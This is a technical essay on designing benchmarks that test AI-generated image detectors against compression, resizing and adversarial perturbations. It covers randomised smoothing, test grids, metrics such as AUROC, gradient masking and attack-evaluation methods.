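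The error rates on Celeb-DF-V2 appear to include images that a detector would have misclassified without any attack. There must be many of these, because the clean AUROC is only about 0.8. Some of the increase in error could therefore come from a shift in the scores of Celeb-DF-V2 images relative to the threshold. The surrogates and the detectors were all trained on FaceForensics++, so the experiment tests the effect of unfamiliar images, not of an attacker who trained on different data.

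Protection also depended on which attacks the training included. When FaceForensics++ images were perturbed with projected gradient descent on the same architecture, untreated detectors misclassified 99.6% of them. Detectors trained on only the other two attacks misclassified 29.7%, and those trained on all three misclassified about 0.1%.

Serrano and colleagues computed every test perturbation, including those they label "white box", on the original, undefended detectors, so these error rates don't measure the retrained detectors' white-box robustness. A new attack computed on the retrained detectors could cause errors that these perturbations didn't. Serrano and colleagues also left different levels of compression to future work, so the study can't show whether adversarial training helped with ordinary processing.

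### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Randomised smoothing is the only one of the three treatments that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies of an image on which the detector gives the majority verdict, when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed verdict then stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

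The argument has three steps:

1. Moving the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies, which can lower the share that gives the majority verdict.
2. For a given $p$, the share falls fastest if the detector's boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. After a move of length $r$, the share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$.
3. This stays above one half, and the majority verdict stays the same, as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

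This expression matches Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error. For an ordinary detector it is reliable only if the boundary is roughly flat, but for a smoothed detector it gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the boundary's shape. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger radius would hold for every possible detector.

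In practice, testers can't calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number as tens or hundreds of thousands per image. If the detector gives the same verdict on all 100,000 copies, a tester can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. For very strong noise of 64 levels ($\sigma = 0.25$), the radius is 0.95.

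A radius of 0.95 is small compared with the changes that matter for detectors. For a 256-by-256 colour image, it covers every perturbation of up to about half a level per pixel value, while most attack studies allow 8 levels. Covering 8 levels would require a radius of 13.9, and therefore noise with a standard deviation more than three times the whole range from black to white. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary processing either, since the average change that Facebook makes to an uploaded image would have a length of about 7 at this size.

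Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other norms, but they may not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues argue in a 2020 paper, cited in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), that smoothing might be unable to certify robustness to per-pixel changes in high-dimensional images. Researchers have also extended smoothing to geometric transformations, an approach that could work better than pixel noise for rotations and shifts.

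The guarantee also ensures only that the verdict won't change, so the verdict can still be wrong. The AIGIBench detectors missed most generated images under noise of just 4 levels, so smoothing these detectors would mostly guarantee that generated images keep passing as real. A detector must first learn to work on noisy images, which is difficult because the traces it relies on are faint. The watermark detector Smoothed StegaStamp had the advantage of a signal designed to survive noise.

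Certifying every picture would also be far too slow for a large platform. X reportedly publishes 3,000 images a second, so running the detector on 100,000 copies of each would require 300 million runs a second.

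## How could one benchmark test both kinds of robustness?

One benchmark can test both by running every detector on the same pictures under each combination of ordinary processing and deliberate attack, at one fixed threshold. A small version with 12 detectors would take about 110 hours on a single graphics processor. Nobody has published results for the full set of combinations. Mavali and colleagues came closest by testing five attacks at each of three levels of processing, but they used only four detectors, too few to show whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated.

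### Matching the images and fixing the threshold

Every test should start from the same source images, so that testers can compare verdicts image by image. Suppose a detector catches 90% of 1,000 generated images before compression and 88% afterwards. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, the difference of 2 points would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. With one set, only the images whose verdict changed contribute to the difference. If the detector missed 30 images it had caught before compression and caught 10 it had missed, the standard error is 0.6 points and the drop is probably real.

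The real and generated images should match in content, size and file format, or a detector can pass by recognising differences in those rather than signs of generation. Testers can describe each photograph in words, generate an image from the description, resize both to the same dimensions and save both at the same JPEG quality. Eddoubi and colleagues did much of this for RAID. Earlier processing of the photographs is harder to match. Ricker and colleagues used a collection of 2,163 photographs from cameras and phones, and warn that some may already have been compressed or resized. Uncompressed camera files, such as the 1,000 photographs in Synthbuster, avoid this problem.

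The threshold should be set on photographs that play no other part in the test. Testers then use the same threshold in every condition, because an operator can't know which uploads someone has attacked. For a false positive rate of 1%, they need about 10,000 calibration photographs. Around 100 of these score above the threshold, and the true rate will typically be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000 photographs, it could be from 0.4% to 1.6%. The calibration set should include processed photographs in stated proportions, since most pictures that reach a platform's detector have already been processed in some way.

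The US standards agency NIST already applies part of this rule. Its *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) requires teams to state their threshold in their submission's file name and to finish all training and tuning before they process the test images.

### Crossing processing with attacks

The core of the benchmark is a grid. One axis is the level of ordinary processing, from none to heavy. The other is the type of attack (none, transfer, query or white-box), with several budgets for each attack.

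Without the unattacked row, nobody can separate the damage an attack does from the damage processing does. Eddoubi and colleagues compressed their perturbed images at JPEG quality 75 and compared the detectors' AUROC on them with AUROC on clean, uncompressed images. At a budget of 16/255, Cavia and colleagues' patch-based detector lost 54.7% of its AUROC before compression and 55.6% after it. The perturbation may have survived compression, or compression may have weakened it while harming the detector by about as much. Testing the detector on compressed images without a perturbation would distinguish between these explanations.

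A benchmark needs to test several levels of processing because the effect can change direction. Demchenko and colleagues compressed and blurred images that had been perturbed with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Compression at quality 90 slightly improved the average performance of the three reconstruction-based detectors because it damaged the perturbation. With stronger compression, the harm to the detectors outweighed this benefit. Testing only light compression would therefore make it look as if compression protects detectors.

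Each attack needs a rule that treats all detectors alike:

- **White-box.** Full knowledge should include the processing that follows, so the attack calculates its gradients through that processing. Otherwise the test would overstate how much an upload protects a detector. The attack should run from the original image and again from a random point nearby, because gradient masking can defeat the first.
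- **Transfer.** All detectors should face perturbations from one fixed pool of surrogates that are not themselves under test. Leave-one-out attacks give each detector a different set of surrogates, and some sets are a poor match for their target. The pool should include at least one surrogate from every family of detectors in the test.
- **Query.** Each image gets the same number of queries, and the attacker sees only what a real service would return.

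The smallest useful budget is 1/255, because rounding in an ordinary image file can erase anything smaller. For the same reason, testers should save each perturbed image as a file and reload it before scoring. Eddoubi and colleagues found that saving as PNG changed AUROC by at most 0.01, but they tested no budget below 8/255. At 8/255, nearly all detectors fail under white-box attack, so the results can't be used to rank them, though their scores still differ under transfer attacks.

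The grid needs enough detectors to answer the main question. If two rankings of 12 detectors were unrelated, their rank correlation would be above 0.59 or below -0.59 only about 5% of the time. With 30 detectors, that threshold falls to 0.36. Testers could also choose the 30 as ten from each of three families and look for a link within each family, where the threshold would be 0.65.

### The order of processing and attack

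An image can be processed before or after an attack. If someone perturbs a picture and then posts it, the platform compresses the perturbed image. But a picture downloaded from a platform has already lost some of its traces before someone perturbs it and submits it directly to a detector.

The earlier checkerboard detector shows why the order matters. A generator leaves a checkerboard pattern with a strength of 2 levels, real photographs have none, and the detector flags an image if the strength is at least 1. Suppose blurring keeps three-quarters of the strength of any such pattern. The table shows how many levels an attacker must change each pixel value by to reach the threshold.

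| Order | To hide a generated image | To make a real photograph look generated |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur, then attack | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Attack, then blur | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Blurring the generated image before the attack reduces its trace to a strength of 1.5, only half a level above the threshold. Blurring it after the attack weakens both the trace and the perturbation, but the threshold stays the same, so the image is still easier to hide than without blur. Discrediting a photograph, however, becomes harder if the blur comes after the attack, because the perturbation must supply the whole pattern and then loses a quarter of it.

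Real processing may not weaken the trace and the perturbation equally. In RAID, compression at quality 75 reduced the loss at 16/255 only from 87.0% to 83.2% for Corvi and colleagues' detector, but from 86.5% to 45.2% for Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector. A benchmark that left out processing after the attack would rate the two detectors as about equally vulnerable.

The table also gives a reason to attack real and generated images separately. One test perturbs only generated images and counts the ones the detector misses, while the other perturbs only real photographs and counts false alarms. When Mavali and colleagues attacked HIVE, the perturbed images from Chameleon mainly caused false alarms, which would not have shown up in a test that perturbed only generated images.

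ImageCLEF's *Deepfake Detection and Generation Task*, a 2026 competition on fake images and audio of real people, published separate results for real and fake items. The second-placed team in image detection correctly classified 99% of the organisers' deepfakes but only 43% and 57% of the images in two sets of real ones. Another entry correctly classified nearly all the real images but only 2% of the deepfakes.

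### Worst-of-k transformations and a random-noise control

The grid measures ordinary processing at the first level of search, with one version of each image. A worst-of-$k$ test adds the next level. Testers draw up a list of $K$ transformations in advance, apply each to a separate copy of every image, and record the number of copies, $f$, on which the detector fails. They can then calculate the result for any smaller number of attempts without running the detector again. If someone picks $k$ transformations from the list at random, the chance that the detector withstands all of them is

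$$\binom{K-f}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}.$$

Averaging this over all images gives the expected worst-of-$k$ accuracy. If the list has 50 transformations and the detector fails on five copies of an image, it passes 90% of the single tests, but its chance of classifying ten different copies chosen at random all correctly is 31%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *WildFakeToolBench*, using 156 image-processing programs based on advice from public websites. A language model chose five settings for each program and image before anyone queried a detector, and the team discarded results with an SSIM below 0.75. A program succeeded on an image if the detector classified any of the remaining versions as real. The average success rate over all programs ranged from 3% to 23% across detectors. The best single program for each detector succeeded on 25% to 100% of images. With up to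 1,275 versions of each image, made with combinations of eight programs, each of the six detectors classified at least one version as real for more than 80% of the images.

That last figure probably overstates the attacker's success, because Li, Jiang and colleagues picked the eight programs by how well they did on the same images. A benchmark should use different images to select its programs, and it should include real photographs, which the 105-image test set lacked. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of detectors that look for traces of autoencoders, reports that every method it compares raised false alarms on degraded real photographs. It also found that resizing and re-saving an image once, or blurring it mildly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points.

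The benchmark's random-noise control should match the attack more closely than RAID's clipped Gaussian noise, which was too short in Euclidean length. One way is to take the adversarial perturbation $\delta$ and flip the sign of each value at random:

$$\delta'_i = s_i\,\delta_i, \qquad s_i = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}.$$

The control then has the same size as the attack, both per pixel and in Euclidean length, apart from small losses where values are clipped at black or white. But random signs break up coarse patterns, and perturbations against CLIP-based detectors are fairly coarse. A second control could keep the strength of each frequency in the perturbation and randomise only where its peaks fall. That preserves the Euclidean length and the coarseness, but not the largest change to a single value.

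### Why equal budgets do not mean equal visibility

A per-pixel budget limits how much any value can change. Visibility also depends on how many values change, whether the changes form coarse or fine patterns, and whether they lie in a smooth sky or in grass. Mavali and colleagues gave all five of their attacks a budget of 8/255 and measured the distortion with LPIPS, where higher means more distortion, and SSIM, where higher means less. The AUROC column repeats the averages for unprocessed images.

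| Attack at 8/255 | LPIPS | SSIM | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.053 | 0.943 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 0.092 | 0.921 | 0.14 |
| Single surrogate | 0.093 | 0.917 | 0.49 |
| Universal | 0.156 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| Diverse input | 0.161 | 0.871 | 0.02 |

The diverse input attack did the most damage, but it also distorted the images three times as much as the query attack, as measured by LPIPS, which may account for part of its advantage over that attack. The ensemble and single-surrogate attacks distorted the images equally, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.49 must have another cause. The same is true of the gap between the diverse input and universal attacks.

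Ordinary processing has no budget at all, so a comparison between processing and attacks needs a shared scale of distortion. Testers could build one in four steps:

1. Measure LPIPS and SSIM between each altered image and its original. They should first return resized images to their original size, and compare a cropped image with the same region of the original.
2. For each attack, plot the detection rate at every budget against the average LPIPS at that budget. Do the same for the levels of processing.
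3. Read off the detection rates at the same LPIPS values, interpolating between the measured points.
4. Repeat the comparison with SSIM.

For example, suppose a transfer attack has an LPIPS of 0.04 at 4/255, where a detector catches 60% of the perturbed images, and 0.10 at 8/255, where it catches 30%. Interpolation gives a detection rate of 45% at an LPIPS of 0.07. If medium processing also has an LPIPS of 0.07 and the detector still catches 80% of those images, the attack harms detection more than processing that distorts the images equally.

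Testers have to measure distortion at each perturbation budget because it may not grow in proportion to the budget. RAID's perturbations had an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, so the first doubling of the budget more than doubled the distortion, but the second didn't.

The fourth step guards against relying on one imperfect measure. At 8/255, RAID's perturbations had nearly the same LPIPS as the ensemble attack by Mavali and colleagues, but a lower SSIM (0.85 versus 0.92). The two studies used different images, which may explain the difference. Eddoubi and colleagues caution that neither measure shows whether people would notice a change, so if the conclusion depends on the measure, only a test with human viewers could resolve it.

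### What to keep hidden

Developers will train on whatever they can see, as one team in the 2026 competition on generated images did with distortions from the validation set. A benchmark should therefore have a public part, which developers can use to find faults, and a hidden part with different generators and transformations. If the two parts are equally difficult, the difference between a detector's results on them indicates how closely its developers have fitted it to the public part. Organisers could check that the parts are equally difficult by testing older detectors whose developers never saw either.

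The benchmark should also keep some surrogates hidden. The detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained on perturbed images resisted similar perturbations well, but gained little or nothing on another dataset. If every surrogate were public, a detector could do well on the transfer attack without becoming much harder to attack by other means.

If outside teams submit attacks too, organisers must hide some of the target detectors from them. Each result the organisers return reveals a little about the hidden detectors, so they also need to limit submissions, as Hopf and colleagues did.

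Developers would have to submit a working program, because query and white-box attacks run the detector repeatedly. In NIST's 2025 evaluation, teams run their own systems and upload a file of scores, which is enough only for fixed images, including images that testers perturbed beforehand. Commercial services are unlikely to share the parameters that white-box attacks need, so their white-box results would be blank, but that would not mean their detectors are robust.

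### Number of tests and computing cost

The table sets out two possible versions. A test cell is one combination of processing and attack for one detector.

| | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 12 | 30 |
| Real images / generated images | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 |
| Processing | None, medium, heavy | None, light, medium, heavy |
| Budgets (out of 255) | 1, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
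| Queries per image | 500 | 10,000, on 1,000 of the images |
| Transformations in the worst-of-$k$ list | 50 | 100 |
| Cells per detector | 40 | 105 |
| Cells in total | 480 | 3,150 |
| Detector runs | 200 million | 11 billion |
| Time on one graphics processor | 110 hours | 6,100 hours |

In the small version, each detector has three cells without an attack. Another 30 cells come from testing three attacks at two budgets under five processing conditions (no processing, or either of two levels applied before or after the attack). The noise control adds six cells, with either no processing or processing afterwards, and the worst-of-$k$ test adds one. Each attack cell contains both attacked real images and attacked generated images.

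The time estimate makes these assumptions:

- Scoring one image takes one run of the detector, and calculating a gradient costs as much as three.
- A white-box attack uses 50 steps from each of two starting points, which is 300 runs per image.
- The transfer attack uses six surrogates and ten steps, or 180 runs per image, and all detectors share the result.
- A graphics processor completes 500 runs a second.

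The white-box attacks then need 6 million runs for each detector in the small version, and the query attacks need 10 million. Everything else is negligible. In the full version, query attacks account for about three-quarters of the total, so running them on fewer images would save the most. Thirty-two processors could finish the full version in about eight days.

The speed is the least certain assumption. Eddoubi and colleagues report that their ensemble attack took 8 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but don't say how many images it covered. If it covered the 72,000 images of one attack algorithm, the rate was about 525 runs a second. Large detectors are far slower. At 2.2 images a second, Ant International's competition entry would need almost three months for the small version. It already fills nearly all of the processor's memory, even without calculating gradients.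 Testers would have to attack such a detector on only a few dozen images.

Retraining detectors could take more computing time than testing them. RAID took up to 18 hours to retrain each detector on four A100s. At that rate, retraining 12 detectors on the same data would take up to 864 GPU-hours. Retraining would separate the effect of a detector's design from that of its training images, but the results would no longer describe the detectors people use. The small version of the benchmark should therefore test released detectors as they are.

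### The AADD challenges

Two competitions at the ACM Multimedia conference come close to covering the combined part of the grid. In both, teams received generated images and altered them so that a set of classifiers would label them as real, while keeping them similar to the originals.

The 2025 edition had four classifiers. The organisers gave teams two, a ResNet and a DenseNet, and kept the others hidden. Eight of the sixteen image subsets were low-quality. According to the University of Catania, which hosts the challenge, the organisers made these by resizing and compressing images to imitate social media. Teams then attacked the degraded images, so this part tested the case where processing comes before the attack.

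Thirteen teams appear in the final ranking. The top score was 2,740, and the fifth-best was less than 5% lower at 2,618. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) report SSIM values between 0.74 and 0.93 for the leading entries. They found that altering an image's compressed representation worked better than altering its pixels directly, and that using several surrogate models improved transfer.

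The 2026 edition reversed the order. According to the University of Catania's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, teams attacked 1,600 generated images, and the organisers then applied randomly chosen processing to the results: JPEG, JPEG AI (a newer standard that compresses images with neural networks) or steps that imitate social media. The organisers had trained eight classifiers, some on the images' frequency components. They released two and tested the submissions on six, presumably the unreleased ones. The score combined SSIM, LPIPS and the share of images that the classifiers labelled as real.

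Of 21 registered teams, ten appear in the final ranking:

| Rank | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FakeBusters@UNISA, University of Salerno | 5,562 |
| 2 | CASALab MSU, University of Salerno | 4,726 |
| 3 | Mizhi Lab, University of Southampton and National University of Defense Technology | 2,846 |
| 10 | AdverSiena, University of Siena | 1,652 |

The winner scored almost twice as much as the third-placed team, a much wider gap than in 2025. The reason is unclear because the organisers published only one total per team, without separate results for each classifier or type of processing. A high score could come from perturbations that survive compression, from good transfer or from high similarity. Scores from the two years also aren't comparable, because the images, classifiers and formulas differ.

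The challenges rank attacks rather than detectors, as a detector benchmark must. The organisers could still fill several cells of the grid with data they probably already have, if they published the results by classifier and processing type and added results for the same images with processing but no attack. Measuring false alarms would need a new test, because teams altered only generated images.

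### Which parts of the grid have results

The table compares published results. "Yes" can mean a single level of processing or a single budget.

| Source | Processing alone | Attack alone | Attack, then processing | Processing, then attack | Worst of many transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushchin and colleagues (competition) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Query, white-box | No | No | No |
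| Eddoubi and colleagues | No | Transfer, white-box | Yes | No | No |
| Mavali and colleagues | Yes | Transfer, query, white-box | Yes | No | No |
| Demchenko and colleagues | Yes | Transfer, white-box | Yes | No | No |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AADD 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AADD 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only AADD 2025 covers processing before the attack, and it has no matching results for unattacked images. No row combines an attack with a worst-of-many test. The studies also use different images, thresholds and detector versions, so nobody can assemble the grid by copying their numbers.

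### What official test schemes ask for

NIST's 2025 plan for image detectors includes no transformation or perturbation tests. Its metrics include AUROC and the TPR at an FPR of 10%. The programme is adversarial in another sense, because some teams aim to build generators whose images are hard to detect, while others build the detectors. NIST's *GenAI Image Generators Specification* covers only fully generated images and excludes pictures merely enhanced with AI tools, for instance by resizing or sharpening. NIST's programme page lists a 2026 image watermark challenge as ongoing, with the evaluation plan still to come, and a new image detection challenge as "coming soon".

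The British government is developing a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors. In *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, it promises consistent standards for assessing all types of detection tools. Its February 2026 case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, describes tests against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The government expects the results to set new standards for industry. The case study doesn't mention compression, other processing or adversarial perturbations, but it is a short overview, so the tests may still include them.

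The EU's rules concern marking more than passive detection. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission's summary calls for machine-readable marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible", but doesn't specify a test of robustness. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), adds that signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and that providers should offer a means of detection.

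Standards bodies have gone further for watermarks. JPEG Trust, an international standards project on the authenticity of media, has a watermarking benchmark that measures how much a mark distorts the image and how many of its 100 bits a decoder misreads after a set of attacks. A 2026 challenge at IEEE ICIP, an image-processing conference, uses criteria from the same project. The grid would also measure distortion and robustness together, but for passive detectors, where all the distortion comes from processing or an attacker. With watermarks, the designer distorts the image to make the mark last.

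## What should such a benchmark report, and how could its scores mislead?

For every cell of the test grid, a benchmark should report how many generated images a detector catches and how many photographs it wrongly flags. It should also show how detection falls as the perturbation budget grows, and what share of images the detector classifies correctly in every test. A single overall score can't replace these results. Scores can also be too high because the attack failed for reasons unrelated to the detector's quality, so testers have to check the attack too.

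### One detector, four results

Suppose we test a detector on four versions of the same 1,000 generated images, using the same threshold each time. The attack is a transfer attack with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how many images in each version the detector flags as generated.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 950 | 200 |
| JPEG compression | 800 | 350 |

Compression makes the detector miss 150 more images when there is no attack, but catch 150 more when there is one, because it damages the attack's perturbation. The average over the two columns is 575 in both rows, so anyone who saw only these averages would conclude that compression makes no difference.

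Other summaries of the same table leave out different things:

| Summary | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, unaltered images | 95% | Any effect of compression or attack |
| Detection rate after JPEG | 80% | The attack |
| Relative drop under attack | 79% | The starting level (a fall from 50% to 10.5% gives the same result) |
| Relative drop, attack then JPEG | 63% | How much of the loss compression causes on its own |
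| Lowest of the four cells | 20% | The other three cells |
| Average of the four cells | 57.5% | Which conditions cause the failures |
| Share of images caught in all four tests | 0–20% | Which test each lost image failed |

The average of all four cells is the most misleading of these. A detector that caught 575 images in every cell would have the same average but catch almost three times as many of the attacked, uncompressed images. The average also depends on how many attacks the testers ran. With three equally effective attacks instead of one, the average would fall to 42.5% for the same detector.

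Weighting each cell by how often it occurs would be more meaningful, but nobody knows those frequencies. If a platform compresses every upload, the detector catches 79.6% of generated images when 1% of them carry a perturbation, but only 57.5% when half do. The frequencies also depend on the detector, because people have more reason to use an attack that works against it.

The four totals don't determine how many images the detector catches in every test. If the 200 images that it catches under attack also pass the other three tests, the share is 20%. If they are exactly the 200 images that it misses after compression, the share is zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the detector is right about version $a$ of image $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then, for $N$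 images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The share of images that a detector classifies correctly in every test can be no higher than its lowest score on any single test. Testers can calculate this share only if they record the detector's verdict on each image in each test. The share can't rise as testers add tests, so it allows comparisons only between detectors that were given the same tests.

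None of these summaries includes false alarms. A program that flagged every picture would catch all 1,000 generated images in each cell, so the benchmark needs a second table for real photographs.

### AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated image higher than a random real one, covers both kinds of error without requiring a threshold. But it can rank detectors differently from the TPR at a fixed FPR, which is the share of generated images caught at a set rate of false alarms. After medium processing in Mavali and colleagues' results, Chen and colleagues' ConvNeXt detector had a higher AUROC than Corvi and colleagues' detector (0.80 against 0.77) but caught fewer generated images at an FPR of 5% (43% against 49%).

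The commercial detector HIVE also had an AUROC of 0.77 when Mavali and colleagues attacked it at 8/255, but it caught only 30% of generated images at an FPR of 5%. An operator would notice the difference between 49% and 30%, which AUROC doesn't show. The benchmark should therefore use detection at a fixed threshold as its main score and AUROC as a supplement.

AUROC also depends on which images the testers attack. Suppose every real image scores 0.2 and every generated image 0.8, and an attack can move any score by 0.4:

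| Images attacked | Scores of real images | Scores of generated images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Generated only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the attack is equally strong and the detector misses every generated image at a threshold of 0.5, but AUROC is 1 in one row and 0 in the other. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is inverted. The operator can't fix this by reversing the verdicts, because that would misclassify every unattacked image.

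Attacking only generated images can be enough to push AUROC below 0.5, if their scores fall below those of unaltered photographs. Attacking both classes makes this much easier. A benchmark should therefore report every AUROC alongside the classes it attacked.

### How a relative drop favours weak detectors

Mavali and colleagues divide the fall in AUROC by the starting AUROC to compare detectors that start from different levels. They avoid the attack success rate, the share of images that an attack fools, because a high rate could come from a strong attack or a weak detector. Eddoubi and colleagues use the name "attack success rate" for the relative fall in AUROC, so two papers can report very different measures under one name.

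The relative drop in AUROC can make a weak detector look more robust than a strong one, because it measures the loss against a floor of zero, although a detector is already useless at 0.5. If three detectors start at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 and all fall to 0.5, they all end up guessing, but their relative drops are 50%, 29% and 17%.

The same thing happens in RAID, where at 16/255 the detector Effort had a smaller relative drop than DDD (20.0% against 24.9%) but a lower AUROC under attack (0.56 against 0.67). Dividing the drop by the detector's advantage over guessing corrects for this, but is unstable for weak detectors. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48, which could easily be chance, would count as a loss of 200%. Reporting the scores before and after the attack side by side avoids both problems.

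### Choosing a budget that separates detectors

If the perturbation budget is too large, every detector scores near zero and their scores are no use for ranking them. In RAID, white-box attacks at 32/255 left all seven detectors with an AUROC of 0.07 or less. The small differences between their scores may reflect only how well the attack happened to work.

Detectors' scores can differ more under transfer attacks, but their ranking can change with the perturbation budget. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of seven detectors with perturbations computed on the other six. Wang and colleagues' detector had the highest AUROC at 8/255 (0.45) but ranked fifth at 32/255 (0.04). Over the same increase in budget, the AUROC of Cavia and colleagues' patch-based detector fell only from 0.41 to 0.31.

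The lead at 8/255 also depended on the attack algorithm. PGD lowered the AUROC of Wang and colleagues' detector by 54%, but the Common Weakness Attack lowered it by 94%. The detector had looked unusually robust at 8/255 only because PGD missed perturbations that the stronger attack found.

A curve of detection rate against attack budget avoids dependence on a single budget. The curve crosses 50% at the median smallest budget that fools the detector, if images the detector misses unaltered are counted as needing a budget of zero. This median is a convenient summary, and it can still distinguish detectors whose detection rates are all zero at a given budget, but it gives little information about the images that are easiest to attack. Suppose the smallest budget that fools one detector is 3/255 for every image, while for another it is 1/255 for 45% of images and 3/255 for the rest. Both have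 a median of 3/255, but at a budget of 2/255 the first still detects every image and the second detects 55%.

For the invented detector with four results, we know only that the median is at most 8/255, since the attack at that budget left fewer than half of the images detected. It could be anywhere from 1/255 to 8/255, a range that covers very different levels of protection.

Large budgets are still useful for checking the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey image. The detector gives that image a single label, which is wrong for either all the real images or all the generated ones. If the detector still classifies some images of each kind correctly under attack, the attack has missed errors that must exist.

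### How a detector can seem robust when it isn't

Gradient masking is one cause of false robustness. If the gradients that PGD follows are zero, random or misleading, the attack can fail even though a small perturbation would fool the detector.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers presented at one conference. Seven relied on gradients being useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

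#### Steps without a useful gradient

Suppose a detector compresses every image as a JPEG before scoring it. Compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

Athalye and colleagues work around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. Let $g$ be the compression and $f$ the rest of the detector. The attack runs the real compression when it calculates the score, but ignores it when it calculates the gradient:

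$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This works because a compressed image is close to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but on average they still move the image towards misclassification.

#### Randomness

A detector might instead resize each image by a random amount before scoring it. The gradient then differs every time, and a perturbation computed for one size may fail at another. The remedy is to average over many random transformations $t$, a method called expectation over transformation:

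$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack fails even then, the testers need to repair the attack before they can conclude anything about the detector.

In a 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two defences to 0%. One defence cleaned ImageNet photographs with steps such as JPEG compression, and the other randomly resized and padded them.

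#### Overconfident scores

Gradients can also vanish in a detector with no defence. Many detectors calculate a number $z$ and convert it into a score $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a generated image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to $1 - f$. If $z = 20$, then $1 - f$ is about two billionths. 32-bit arithmetic rounds $f$ to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero.

Dividing $z$ by 10 before calculating the loss solves the problem. The verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but $1 - f$ is now 0.12 and the attack has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried such a division on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry in the gradient had been zero and PGD had barely worked, but after the division PGD estimated the classifier's robustness much more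 accurately.

Two-class classifiers can have this problem too. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks on three convolutional networks failed for some images, even with no limit on the perturbation. The networks had no defences, and the attacks failed because of numerical instability.

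Synthetic image detectors also have two classes, and Diao and colleagues found gradient masking in some of them. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to start the search from random points near the original image, which can help with this problem. They note that at least ten starting points have proved effective.

### Stronger attacks and checks on them

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, the Square attack, needs no gradients. Croce and Hein tested over 50 published classifiers and, for all but two, found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. For 13 classifiers,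 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

Testers have to modify AutoAttack before applying it to a detector. One of its two PGD versions uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. A detector has no third output, and using the second instead would make the ratio always 1 or −1, so its gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues adapted the loss for two classes. A benchmark should therefore state which version of AutoAttack it used.

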